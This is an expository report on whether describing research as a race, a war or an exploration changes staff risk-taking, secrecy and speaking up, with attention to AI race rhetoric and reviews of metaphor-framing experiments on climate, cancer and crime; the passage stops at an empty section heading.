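# Mission framing, project metaphors and safety behavior in research organizations

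## The question and the terms it needs

Mission framing is how an organization's leaders describe the purpose of its work and what kind of undertaking it is. Leaders of large research projects tend to describe the work as a race to be first, a war effort against an enemy, or a journey into the unknown. Such language appears throughout the history of the atomic bomb and of spaceflight. It is now common in talk about artificial intelligence (AI), where critics blame the word "race" in particular for haste and secrecy. Whether the language itself changes how carefully people work is an empirical question, and the relevant research is scattered across psychology, experimental economics, workplace safety and history.

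A hypothetical laboratory has 200 staff, a budget of $40 million, a deadline eighteen months away and two rivals working on the same device. Its director could announce the project in three ways. She could tell staff that two other groups want the same prize and that only the first to finish will count. She could say that a hostile power is close to having the device and that the country depends on them. Or she could say that nobody knows what lies ahead and that the laboratory is setting out to learn. The budget, the deadline and the rivals are the same in each case.

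Ten weeks later, a test engineer sees a reading she can't explain. Repeating the test would take nine days. She has to decide whether to repeat it, whether to tell her manager, and whether to ask a university friend who knows the instrument or keep the reading from outsiders. Do any of these choices depend on which speech she heard?

### Frames, missions and safety behavior

A frame is a way of describing something that emphasizes some features and leaves others out. A factory manager who reports "29 days without an injury" and one who reports "an injury this month" may be describing the same thirty days. In their review *The Psychology of Framing*, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) distinguish the frame in a message from the frame in a listener's head. A research director who calls a project a "race" controls only the message. Her engineer may hear the word and think of the last three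 projects that management called races.

The same review lists what the idea of a competition brings to mind: competitors, winners, losers, rank and score. The list doesn't include hazards to bystanders or the option of sharing a result with the other side. But according to the review, every message has to take some form, which makes it hard to test the race speech against a neutral one. Even a "plain" announcement that mentions the budget and the deadline but not the rivals is a frame.

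Mission framing covers more than a single metaphor or speech. A vaccine company's chief executive frames the mission as a race by opening every staff meeting with the number of days since a competitor began its trial, even if the word "race" never comes up.

In this report, safety behavior means how much risk people accept, what they keep secret, and whether they raise concerns. An engineer who skips a nine-day repeat test accepts a risk. A chemist who leaves a failed batch out of the report to a partner company keeps a secret. Secrecy is harder to interpret than the other two because it can increase or reduce safety. Hiding a failed test from an inspector is dangerous, but so is publishing the recipe for a pathogen. A finding that a frame makes people more secretive therefore doesn't by itself show that it makes them less safe.

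Raising concerns is called voice. It means telling someone with the power to act about a problem or a doubt, as when an engineer takes an odd reading to her manager. Morrison (2014), in *Employee Voice and Silence*, describes upward voice, in which employees volunteer concerns, suggestions or information to someone above them, and counts withholding such input as silence. *Speaking up under constraints*, which is about young construction workers, counts hazard reports and proposals for safer methods as voice.

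Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2019), in *Walking the Plank*, point out that a person can say nothing because she is afraid to speak or because nothing worries her, and they treat concern and speech as independent dimensions. A race speech might leave the engineer just as worried about the reading but less willing to mention it, or it might stop her from worrying. A manager who counts complaints would see the same drop either way, but the remedies differ because a confidential hotline does nothing for someone who has no concern to report.

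Safety climate is the shared view among staff of how much safety matters when it conflicts with speed or output. If everyone on a drilling crew knows that the foreman signs the checklist unread in the last week of the quarter, the crew has a poor safety climate, even if posters on the wall promote safety. According to *Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident*, a study of where safe behavior at work comes from, safety climate develops as employees learn from repeated dealings with leaders and colleagues what the organization expects and rewards. On that account, staff will treat a speech about safety as one piece of evidence among many and compare it with others, such as who gets promoted.

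Psychological safety is the shared belief that a person will not be punished for speaking up or admitting error. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) introduced the team version, a shared belief that "the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking". A junior nurse works in such a team if they expect thanks, or at worst mild annoyance, for telling a surgeon that the sponge count is off. A workplace can have a strong safety climate without psychological safety. A chemical plant may put safety ahead of output every time and still fire an operator who admits to leaving a valve open, and the next operator who makes a mistake will then probably hide it.

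### Words and incentives arrive together

The question is hard to answer mainly because leaders tend to say "race" when there is a rival and a deadline. Both are part of the incentive structure, meaning the real rewards, deadlines and rivals people face, however anyone describes them. If staff at the laboratory cut corners after the race speech, the cause may be the speech or the two rivals. Comparing many laboratories doesn't solve this problem, since a director who likes race talk may also set tighter deadlines, pay larger bonuses for speed and attract recruits who enjoy a contest.

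Writers on AI often conflate describing AI development as a race with the race itself. An article in Lawfare argues that the race framework "corrodes safety by rewarding speed over caution". If "framework" means a policy of racing, the claim is about incentives and may well be right. If it means the description, the claim is incomplete, because a description doesn't itself reward anyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is clearer, attributing secrecy and corner-cutting to the competition itself and to the fear of what a winner could do with its lead. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, separate the risks of the race narrative from those of an actual race. They add that the rhetoric partly reflects real shifts, such as companies competing for a small pool of researchers.

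There are three ways the words and the behavior could be connected.

1. **The words act by themselves.** "Race" makes the engineer feel hurried or bold even though she already knows everything about the rivals, the deadline and her own bonus.
2. **The words only report the incentives.** The rivals and the deadline do all the work, and she would have skipped the repeat test after any of the three speeches.
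3. **The words change what staff believe the incentives are.** She doesn't know how close the rivals are or how management would take a nine-day delay. The director does know, so the choice of "race" tells her something.

Flusberg and colleagues lean toward something like the third account for framing in general, because they regard most framing effects as sensible responses to messages that carry different information. Economists have tested a similar idea in games where players decide how much to give to a common pot. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), for example, the effect of the game's name disappeared once the researchers controlled for players' beliefs.

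The accounts make different predictions. Suppose someone shows the engineer the rivals' actual progress and a written promise that the delay will not count against her. If the words act by themselves, the race speech should still change what she does. If they work through her beliefs, its effect should shrink or vanish. If they only report the incentives, there was never an effect to shrink, and what should move her is a change in the rivals or the deadline. (Nothing forces a choice of just one. A speech could have a small direct effect and a larger one through beliefs.)

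The practical advice differs as well. If the wording itself changes behavior, a laboratory could get safer work with little effort by giving a better speech. If the wording only reflects the incentives, a gentler speech won't make the work safer, and it may do harm if it hides a real pressure from the people who have to manage it. If the wording works by changing what staff believe, its accuracy matters most. For example, a director who says "race" when the nearest rival is three years behind is misinforming her staff about how much time they have.

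Calling AI development a race can also make it one. The Bennett School (2026), a school of public policy at Cambridge, describes a collection of essays on AI geopolitics which warns that race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling. Verity Harding, who directs the project behind the essays and was DeepMind's first global head of policy, said that heads of government who believe they are in a life-or-death race "will react accordingly", as Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports. The same thing could happen between two laboratories. One director says "race", her staff speed up, the rival notices and speeds up too, and within a year the description is true. By then the words have changed the incentives, and a researcher who joins later will find only a real race with people talking about it.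 The essays argue that race framing can be self-fulfilling, but they do not measure the effect.

### Reading effect sizes

Studies of safety behavior measure different things. One may use a risk rating and another a count of reported hazards, so researchers convert the results into effect sizes to compare them. The two common effect sizes are d and r.

The measure d is the size of the difference between two groups, calculated as the gap between their averages divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical person's score is from the group average. Suppose engineers rate their willingness to skip the repeat test from 0 to 100. Those who heard the race speech average 55, those who heard the exploration speech average 50, and the standard deviation is 20. Then d = (55 − 50) / 20 = 0.25. If the scores follow a bell curve and we draw one engineer at random from each group,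 the one who heard the race speech will be more willing to skip the test in about 57 out of 100 pairs, compared with 50 if the speeches had no effect.

The correlation r measures how strongly two things go together across people or teams, such as safety climate and the number of concerns raised. It runs from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to +1. At r = 0.3, again assuming bell curves, about 60 of every 100 teams in the upper half on climate would also be in the upper half on concerns. The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested a rule of thumb that treats a d of 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The corresponding values for r are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

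Small studies give imprecise estimates of effect size. With only 20 engineers in each group, a measured d of 0.25 is compatible with a true effect anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9. A larger effect is also not always more important. A small shift in how thousands of people treat a rare but catastrophic hazard may matter more than a large shift in how students fill in a form.

### What each kind of evidence can show

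A laboratory experiment is the cleanest way to separate the effects of words from those of incentives. The researcher randomly assigns people to hear different speeches and holds the rival, the deadline and the pay fixed, so any difference in behavior must come from the wording or from chance. She can also do the reverse and study the competition, as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) does with a two-player race. Experiments are less realistic, though, because sessions are usually short, the stakes are low, and many experiments record what people say they would do instead of what they do.

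Some famous wording effects have also proved fragile. Flusberg and colleagues discuss a 1974 experiment by Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer, in which viewers of filmed car crashes estimated a speed of 40.8 miles per hour when the question contained "smashed" and 31.8 when it contained "contacted". Later studies have not consistently reproduced the result. Critics also argued that the verb may have changed people's answers without changing their memory of the crash. Similarly, if "race" raises a risk rating in an experiment, it may have changed the rating without changing what people think about the risk.

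Noort and colleagues tried to observe behavior more directly. In three studies with a total of 273 participants, they presented people with a wooden plank that looked too weak to walk across and watched whether the participants objected. Participants' later reports about speaking up did not consistently match the behavior the researchers had seen.

A field trial also uses random assignment, but in a working organization. Half of a company's teams might hear a different account of the mission for six months, while working under their usual managers and with their careers at stake. Such a trial can show whether a change in message still has an effect during ordinary work. But teams talk to each other, which blurs the comparison, and researchers cannot randomly assign real rivals. Disasters are too rare to use as an outcome measure, so trials have to rely on substitutes such as hazard reports.

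Workplace records include staff surveys, incident logs and reports of near misses, events that ended well only by luck. NASA's *SMA Program Profile*, for example, describes a safety culture survey that covers each of the agency's centers and draws on thousands of employees. Such records can show which factors occur together, on a larger scale than laboratory studies can, but they rarely show what causes what. Even a simple trend can be ambiguous, since a jump in reported concerns may mean more hazards or more trust. Surveys of voice have a further problem, because people who stayed silent about a concern may also be reluctant to say so in a survey. By Noort and colleagues' count, 76 percent of academic publications on safety voice rely on reports from employees or their supervisors. Cockpit voice recordings are a rare exception, because they preserve what the crew said at the time.

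A case history follows one organization through its letters, memos and testimony. It can show what leaders told staff and whether talk of a race came before or after the shortcuts. It can also cover dangers that researchers could not ethically create in an experiment. One well-documented project in which staff kept objecting under a war frame is enough to refute the claim that war talk always silences people. Case histories cannot show how often war talk does so, because historians tend to pick projects that ended in triumph or disaster, and because there is no comparison case, such as a Manhattan Project with the same physicists and the same enemy whose director called it an exploration.

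## How a description of the work could change behavior

Psychologists and management researchers have proposed several ways the director's choice of speech could affect what the test engineer does about her odd reading. The six that matter most here come largely from research on news stories, negotiations and ordinary companies, so applying them to a research laboratory takes some guesswork. Only one depends on staff guessing what their leader wants. The other five could in principle affect someone who already knows about the rivals, the deadline and her own bonus.

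### Structure that comes with a metaphor

A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another, and listeners carry over more than the speaker mentions. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson made this idea famous in 1980. Flusberg and colleagues, who build on it, call the process schematic structuring. Neither story needs to mention a bill for readers to assume that Isabel got one after ordering a burger at a restaurant, but not after ordering one at a friend's barbecue. In the same way, "battle" brings to mind two opposing sides, allies, enemies and possible surrender, while "journey" brings to mind a path, a destination and obstacles.

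How a project is described affects what counts as a problem. When The Economist wrote in 2020 that Americans liked their postal service "despite billions in losses", a reader replied that a service costs money rather than loses it, and that nobody calls the military's budget a loss. Similarly, a research team that sees its project as a race would count nine days spent repeating a test as lost ground, while a team that sees it as an expedition may consider that work the purpose of the project.

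In one experiment in the review, participants read about a cancer researcher who imagined her work either as scaling a mountain or as working on a puzzle, and then predicted how she would proceed. Gaining ground with simple methods matched the mountain metaphor, and testing completely novel theories matched the puzzle. Across this and other topics, people were about 10 percent more likely to pick the answer that matched their metaphor. But predicting someone else's behavior is very different from choosing a test schedule.

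A metaphor can also imply a structure that doesn't fit the situation. Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that AI development is not clearly an arms race, because going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish developer. She thinks people can race hard even when the situation doesn't reward it, and compares AI developers to chess champions who are playing aggressively although they aren't in a tournament.

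A simpler explanation would be priming, in which a word briefly makes related ideas easier to bring to mind. For example, people who have just read "table" recognize "chair" faster. If priming alone explained the change in behavior, the engineer would also become hastier after seeing "race" on a poster for a charity run.

Flusberg and colleagues describe an experiment that counts against this. Participants read a report about rising crime in a city. Those whose report called crime a "beast" proposed more enforcement, such as building jails, than those whose report called it a "virus". In another version, participants supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without the metaphor. The two groups' proposals did not differ, so the word had an effect only when it described the crime. If this holds for laboratories, banning the word "race" would achieve little if leaders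 kept describing the work as a race in other terms.

A metaphor alone is unlikely to have a large effect. Two meta-analyses found that metaphors were only slightly more persuasive than literal language (r = 0.07 and r = 0.09). The correlation reached 0.42 in studies where a single, novel metaphor appeared early in a message about a familiar subject. "Race" is already a familiar metaphor to people who work in research, but repetition may make up for some of the lost novelty, since metaphors have more effect when the speaker extends them through the whole message.

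### Values and guesses about the leader

A frame can also change how much each part of a situation matters to a person without changing what she believes about it. In a 1997 experiment that Flusberg and colleagues describe, students read a news story about a proposed Ku Klux Klan rally at their university. One version presented the rally as a test of free speech and the other as a threat to public safety. Students who read the free-speech version were more willing to tolerate the rally, and the difference depended on how much importance they gave to free speech and public order. They were no faster than the other students at recognizing words such as "liberty", which is further evidence against priming.

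The test engineer presumably already cares about finishing the device, getting the measurements right and protecting her country. Describing the work as a race probably gives more weight to speed, describing it as a war to loyalty and protection, and describing it as exploration to discovery. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the same kind of trade-off in American politics, where officials and AI firms present temporary privacy and security risks as acceptable in exchange for a lasting lead. Its argument is about legislation, though, and doesn't show that engineers inside the firms weigh risks the same way.

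Staff may also ask why the director chose those words. Flusberg and colleagues give the example of a woman who is asked about her blind date, pauses, and says he was nice. Her friend concludes that there won't be a second date. The director never mentioned delays, but an engineer who hears the race speech may similarly conclude that management would dislike a nine-day delay, and she may well be right.

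An experiment on how people rate a basketball player suggests that such guesses matter less to people who already know the facts. People who knew little about the sport valued a player more highly when they read that he made 60 percent of his free throws than when they read that he missed 40 percent. Fans of the professional league rated him the same either way, because they knew the record was poor. A new recruit should therefore respond more to the director's speech than a manager who has seen the rivals' results would.

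Listeners draw conclusions about the speaker too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts a New Yorker report that Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can do.) One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. Staff who think their director's speech is a sales pitch too might ignore it. They might also conclude that exaggeration is normal at the laboratory, which would make the test reports less reliable.

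A description can also change behavior more slowly, by influencing who wants to join. When job advertisements used more stereotypically masculine wording, readers assumed that more men worked in the occupation, and women were less interested in the jobs because they expected not to belong. A laboratory that advertises for warriors may similarly hire different engineers than it would with neutral wording.

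### Gains, losses and threats

The psychologist E. Tory Higgins distinguished two ways of pursuing a goal. People with a promotion focus pursue it eagerly and look for gains, while people with a prevention focus pursue it vigilantly and try to avoid mistakes. A person's focus is partly a stable trait and partly a response to circumstances such as leadership and group norms. A speech might shift a person's focus through those circumstances.

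Wallace, Little and Shull connected the two kinds of focus to safety in *The Moderating Effects of Task Complexity on the Relationship Between Regulatory Foci* (2008). They gave 151 students a questionnaire about their focus, trained them for about two hours and had them fly a simulated attack helicopter. The mission was either easy, with flat terrain and clear weather, or complex, with difficult terrain, poor visibility and moving targets. In both missions, students with more promotion focus were more productive and students with more prevention focus were safer. In the complex mission, students with more promotion focus were also less safe, and students with more prevention focus were less productive.

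The researchers' explanation is that a hard task leaves people with enough attention for only one goal. An airport screener can be both quick and careful on a quiet afternoon but has to choose on a busy Monday morning. Research on a new device is probably more like the busy morning. But the researchers only measured the focus students already had, so the study can't show that a speech would produce either kind of focus.

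Describing research as exploration seems likely to encourage a promotion focus, because discovery is a gain, while describing it as a war seems likely to encourage a prevention focus, because there is something to protect. Describing it as a race is harder to classify, because a laboratory may be behind and trying to win or ahead and trying to keep its lead.

Talk of losses may also make people gamble. In the best-known framing experiment, which Flusberg and colleagues retell, participants chose between a program with a certain result and one that was a gamble, both against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the results were described as lives saved, 72 percent chose the certain program, but when equivalent results were described as deaths, 78 percent chose the gamble. A war speech could therefore make the engineer more careful with her instruments but also more willing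 to try a risky shortcut once defeat looks certain.

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, proposed that a threat to vital interests affects individuals, groups and organizations in similar ways. Attention narrows, people use fewer sources of information, and fewer, more senior people make the decisions. Together, they argued, these changes push everyone toward the response they have practiced most. In the laboratory, the director might start approving purchases that team leaders used to approve, and the engineer's reading would have to pass through more people to reach anyone who could stop the test. A practiced response is useful in a fire, but much less useful when nobody can explain a reading.

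Staw and colleagues built this theory from earlier research without collecting new data, and much of it remains unsettled. In their 2025 literature review, *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode and Mazzei still ask researchers to clarify which threats produce rigid responses and under what conditions.

Griffin, Tesluk and Jacobs (1995), in *Bargaining cycles and work-related attitudes*, expected union members to think more alike while their contract was under negotiation, and the teachers they surveyed in a negotiation year did hold more similar attitudes. This could be because a threat discouraged disagreement, or because the teachers had all been to the same union meetings. The negotiations were also real, whereas a speech that compares a project to a war can only have this effect on staff who believe there is an enemy.

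### Rules that drop out of view

A grand purpose might lead someone to break a rule she normally respects, and this could happen in two quite different ways. First, she may be aware of the rule but decide that the purpose matters more. For example, an engineer might approve an untested part because the war can't wait, knowing which procedure she is skipping. This is an extreme case of giving some values more weight than others.

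A description of the work may also keep someone from noticing that an ethical question has come up. Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004), in *Ethical Fading*, argue that people deceive themselves in ways that let them act selfishly while believing they kept to their principles. Euphemisms make this easier, as does a series of small steps, each only slightly worse than the last. For example, a manager who "streamlines the validation schedule" may never think of himself as skipping safety tests.

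Their theory is about self-interest, so applying it to a noble cause extends it. Mendoza College of Business' *Stumbling Into Bad Behavior* partly supports this extension, arguing that people can lose sight of the ethical side of a decision when they concentrate on shared goals such as quarterly earnings. Saving the country is a more absorbing shared goal than quarterly earnings, and easier to feel good about.

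*Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations* (Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman, 2019) treats framing as central to the process. If a person doesn't see a decision as involving ethics when she makes it, her values don't affect it, however sincerely she holds them. The paper adds that people expect to behave well and later remember behaving better than they did. On this account, staff surveys would miss the problem both before and after the fact, because the engineer would sincerely promise in January to report any odd reading and in December would sincerely remember having been more open than she was.

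Rees and colleagues cite an experiment in which negotiators who faced a loss were more likely to lie and to seek insider information than those who faced a gain, but only under time pressure. A laboratory that is behind in a race faces both a loss and time pressure. In another experiment, people who could win $100 misrepresented information more than people who could win $1. Rees and colleagues suggest that ethical fading might explain this too, but they are reinterpreting older results, and ordinary greed would also explain it. A direct test would be to remind an engineer of the relevant rule just before she decides. The reminder should change her decision if she hadn't been thinking about the rule, but make little difference if she had already considered it and judged the mission more important.

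### What the theories predict

The table applies the six mechanisms to the director's three speeches, with the same budget, deadline and rivals in each case. "Secrecy" means keeping information from outsiders. The entries are deductions from the theories, and for some of them the opposite deduction would also be reasonable.

| Mechanism | Race frame | War frame | Exploration frame |
|---|---|---|---|
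| Structure from the metaphor | More risk, more secrecy, less voice | More risk, more secrecy, less voice | More risk, less secrecy, more voice |
| Weight given to values | More risk, more secrecy, less voice | Risk unclear, more secrecy, less voice | Risk unclear, less secrecy, more voice |
| Guesses about what the leader wants | More risk, more secrecy, less voice | Risk unclear, more secrecy, less voice | Less risk, less secrecy, more voice |
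| Promotion or prevention focus | If behind, more risk and fewer warnings; if ahead, the reverse; secrecy unclear | Less risk unless a loss looks certain, more secrecy, more warnings | More risk, secrecy unclear, more ideas but fewer warnings |
| Response to threat | Like war, but weaker | Reliance on familiar routines, more secrecy, less voice | Little effect |
| Grand purpose and ethical fading | More risk, more secrecy, less voice | More risk, more secrecy, less voice | More risk, secrecy unclear, less voice |

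The predictions for a war framing conflict most sharply on whether people will speak up. A prevention focus should make people quicker to report danger, while a threat should make them less willing to disagree with the people in charge. Both could be true, because people may report outside dangers more readily but stay silent about flaws in their leaders' plans. The engineer might report a missing notebook within the hour but keep quiet about the reading that would delay the device. A researcher who counted all reports together could find no change.

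Describing the work as exploration creates a different problem. It should encourage questions (a later section covers Edmondson's related research on leaders who present a new task as something to learn), but it also leads people to expect obstacles. The engineer might bring her reading to the weekly meeting. If her colleagues find it fascinating, agree that surprises are part of the work, and go ahead with the next test, speaking up has not made the laboratory safer.

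For a team that is behind, the predictions mostly agree that race talk increases risk-taking. A study that found more risk-taking after a race speech would therefore fit nearly every row of the table and would do little to show which mechanism was at work. To find that out, the researcher would have to vary something else, such as how much staff know about the rivals, or whether the team is ahead or behind.

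### Race talk about AI as a hypothesis

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh applied this concern to AI in 2018. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, they list possible risks of the race narrative and of an actual race, including cutting corners on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. They also suggest that framing the rush to build powerful AI differently could encourage collaboration.

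*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) draws on their paper and makes a stronger claim. It says that the race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes technical precautions and dialogue between companies less likely, and that thinking in terms of in-groups and out-groups has intensified along with it. But the quoted phrase assumes that the narrative and the reality have the same effect, which someone would have to test.

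Within a laboratory, the hypothesis is that staff who hear race talk skip more repeat tests, share less and raise fewer doubts than colleagues who face the same incentives but hear another description. Between laboratories or countries, it is that race talk helps bring about the race it describes. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, China may not be racing now but may feel compelled to if the race narrative takes hold. An article in Transformer, based on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, gives a possible example. The US government opened its 2025 AI Action Plan by declaring that the country is in a race for global dominance in AI. At a meeting in Shanghai that summer, a Chinese participant said that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. None of the six mechanisms covers this effect, because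 the people whose position it weakens did not work for the speaker. The evidence for it here is one remark, and a Chinese audience could have been reacting to the plan's policies, such as removing regulatory barriers, rather than to its opening.

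## Experiments that compare war, race and journey metaphors

*Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change* (Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau, 2017) directly compared war and race metaphors, though its subject was climate change rather than a research project. The study used three versions of a short news article about American efforts to cut carbon emissions. One described the efforts as a war against climate change, another described them as a race against it, and a third, literal version called climate change an issue. About 3,000 Americans took part online, according to The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. The war and race articles differed only in their metaphorical phrases. For example, the United States wanted to "combat" excessive energy use in the war version and "go after" it in the race version.

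People who read the war version saw more urgency and risk in climate change than people who read the race version, and said they were more willing to change their habits to save energy. This was true whether the article's goals were in the near or the distant future. People who read the literal version tended to fall between the two groups.

In this experiment, the war frame made people more worried about a danger and readier to take precautions against it than the race frame did. If either frame made people careless, it was the race frame, but that is uncertain because people who read the literal version only "tended" to fall between the other two groups. The researchers suggest that war reminds readers of death, destruction and the consequences of defeat, so they want to avoid losing. That fits the earlier prediction that a war frame encourages a prevention focus.

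This result may not fully carry over to a laboratory, because the enemy in the climate articles was the hazard itself. A director who declares war usually declares it on a rival or a hostile country, while the hazard is the device on her own test bench. If war metaphors make people take the enemy more seriously, a test engineer may become more worried about the rival but no more worried about an odd reading from the device. The result would transfer best to a director who declared war on accidents. The race metaphor has a similar problem, because the opponent in the articles was climate change and no competitor could finish first.

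The articles also differed in more than metaphor, at least between the war and literal versions. *The climate battle in America* (Gaele, Okonski and Martinez-Cruz, 2025) reprints both texts. Where the literal version has "the use of natural resources", the war version has "the destruction of natural resources". "Destruction" isn't especially military, but it is a stronger claim about how bad things are, and it could raise a reader's sense of risk even without the war metaphor.

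A clear result from 3,000 people can also be a small one. If the readers were split evenly among the three versions, each version had about 1,000 readers, enough for a comparison between two versions to detect an effect as small as d = 0.13 about 80% of the time.

Gaele and colleagues later tested the war frame on 126 Americans, half of them liberal Democrats and half conservative Republicans. They made the war text more frightening, with extra exclamation marks and a line about keeping the enemy away, and removed the dates from the literal text. They did not test a race frame. On a scale from 7 to 42, support for climate action rose from 28.9 to 29.6 among people who read the war text and fell from 29.4 to 29.2 among those who read the literal text. The researchers take this as support for the war frame, because the rise was statistically significant and the fall wasn't. But the two changes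 differ by only about one point, or roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, and most of the rise came from Democrats. Fear increased in both groups, and their final fear scores did not differ reliably. The result is in the same direction as that of the 2017 study but adds little evidence.

### Cancer as a battle or a journey

The closest thing to a test of the exploration frame comes from research on cancer. *The War on Prevention II* (Hauser and Schwarz, 2019) reports four online studies with 971 people, most of whom were not patients. In two studies, participants read about Susan, a school bus driver, whose doctor would help her either "treat her cancer" or "fight the cancer that has invaded and attacked her body". In the other two, they read about Joe, who faced either a daily battle against the disease or a daily journey with it. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how difficult, grueling,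 arduous and exhausting the treatment would be.

Battle language made treatment seem harder in all four studies, but the difference was statistically reliable in only two. Hauser and Schwarz pooled the four and estimated an effect size of d = 0.23, with a 95 percent interval from 0.10 to 0.35. In the two studies that compared battle with journey, the average difficulty ratings were 6.12 for battle and 5.96 for journey in one, and 6.37 and 6.01 in the other. Together, these two studies imply a d of about 0.29. Neither included a version of Joe's story without a metaphor, so the battle metaphor may have discouraged readers or the journey metaphor may have reassured them.

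One of the journey studies also measured fatalism, the belief that nothing a person does will prevent cancer. On a five-point scale, people who had read about a battle averaged 2.53 and people who had read about a journey averaged 2.24 (r = 0.17). This is the more worrying finding for a laboratory, where the equivalent belief would be that accidents happen whatever anyone does. But it is less certain than it appears, because 19 percent of the battle group quit the survey before reaching these questions, compared with 11 percent of the journey group. Hauser and Schwarz doubt that this affected the result, but they had no answers from the people who left.

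The other journey study came closest to the engineer's situation, in which someone notices a warning sign and has to decide whether to tell a person who can do something about it. Participants imagined finding a worrying change in a breast or testicle and marked which of 15 reactions they would have, such as trying not to think about it. Hauser and Schwarz expected the battle group to be vigilant, like soldiers, but 33 percent of that group gave three or more delaying answers, against 30 percent of the journey group. With only 200 participants, those figures are compatible with a true share anywhere from about 9 percentage points lower in the battle group to 17 points higher. So the study provides no evidence that war talk makes people quicker to report trouble, but it could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

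Other measures in the same studies showed no effect either. In the first study, battle language didn't change how long people thought Susan's treatment would take, how much effort they expected her to make, or how much control they thought she had over her recovery. A metaphor that changed someone's whole picture of an illness would probably have changed at least one of these.

Research on other health messages gives more support to combative metaphors. Hauser and Schwarz cite experiments in which people became more willing to get a flu vaccine after reading about the flu as a beast or an army, and more willing to wear sunblock after reading about a hostile sun. Yet in their own earlier work, presenting cancer as an enemy made people less inclined to cut back on things that raise their risk of it. War metaphors may encourage precautions that feel like fighting but do little to encourage restraint.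 A laboratory that sees its work as a war might then readily install alarms and post guards but resist a nine-day pause to repeat a test. This is a guess based on a handful of health studies, but an experiment could test it.

Lancaster University's *When talking about cancer, metaphors matter* (2019) describes a second set of experiments, five in all, in which 1,629 participants read about a man either battling cancer or on a journey with it. Those who read about a battle were more likely to think he would feel guilty for not doing enough if he didn't recover, and less likely to think he could make peace with his experience. If the same held for research staff, a failed test would feel more like a personal failing under a war metaphor. That might make the engineer try harder or keep the failure to herself.

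Joe's journey is still a poor stand-in for exploration. Explorers volunteer to go where nobody has been, but Joe did not choose to go, and the cancer text mentions many people who have written about the same path and can console him. The text also does not suggest that a surprise along the way could be interesting, which is most of what a director means when she tells her staff that they are setting out to learn.

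### The dispute over beasts and viruses

Much of the wider confidence in metaphor effects rests on the "beast" and "virus" experiments mentioned earlier. Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky designed them and at first let people propose their own solutions. In later versions, people chose from five measures: street patrols, longer prison sentences, education reform, welfare and jobs, or neighborhood watches. Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted patrols, prison and neighborhood watches as enforcement, which again got more support from people who read the "beast" report.

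Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, questioned the design. The original report also said that the city had been "in good shape" and that its "defense systems have weakened", so a reader could extend either metaphor through the whole text. There was no neutral version, and nobody had asked participants for their opinions before they read the report. Steen and colleagues added a version that called crime a "problem", wrote a plainer report without the supporting phrases, and measured opinions before and after reading in two of their four experiments.

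None of the four experiments showed an effect of the metaphor. Simply reading about crime did change people's minds. On a scale from 0 to 2, where 2 means choosing enforcement twice, the average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in a Dutch experiment and from 0.75 to 1.15 in an American one, with no reliable difference between the metaphors. The first three experiments had about 250 participants each and would probably have missed a small effect. The fourth had 1,026, and the averages were 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem".

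Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the public had changed its mind about neighborhood watches. They had asked people to rate each measure from 0 (pure social reform) to 100 (pure enforcement). Neighborhood watches scored 59 in 2011 and 37 in 2014, while ratings of the other measures barely changed. They therefore reclassified the watches as reform and reanalyzed the relevant part of the fourth Steen experiment together with a new one of their own, 876 people in all. With the watches counted this way, 34.0 percent of "beast" readers and 29.6 percent of "virus" readers chose enforcement.

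This reply has some support, because the new ratings came from separate participants who weren't choosing a policy. But under the old classification, the same 876 answers appeared to show the opposite effect, with "virus" readers favoring enforcement. Because the effect's direction depends on how one answer option is classified, it supports only weak conclusions.

Their second new experiment is more convincing because it dropped the ambiguous option. They asked 521 people to choose between more patrols and education reform. Among "beast" readers, 61.0 percent chose patrols, compared with 53.4 percent of "virus" readers. This 7.6-point gap was barely statistically significant. The gap between parties was about three times as large, with 70.7 percent of Republicans and 48.8 percent of Democrats choosing patrols. *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in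 reasoning* returned to the original method, in which people propose their own measures, and also reproduced the main effect. The most likely explanation for the dispute is that the effect exists, amounts to a few percentage points, and disappears easily.

In their reply, Thibodeau and Boroditsky found that readers who had forgotten the metaphor a few minutes later were just as affected as those who remembered it. Asking a laboratory's staff whether they recall the director's speech would therefore be a bad way to find out whether it had influenced them. Thibodeau and Boroditsky also argued that "problem" is not a neutral substitute for "beast", because it changes how vivid and severe the crime seems. The literal version of the climate article is open to the same objection.

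### The usual size of the effect

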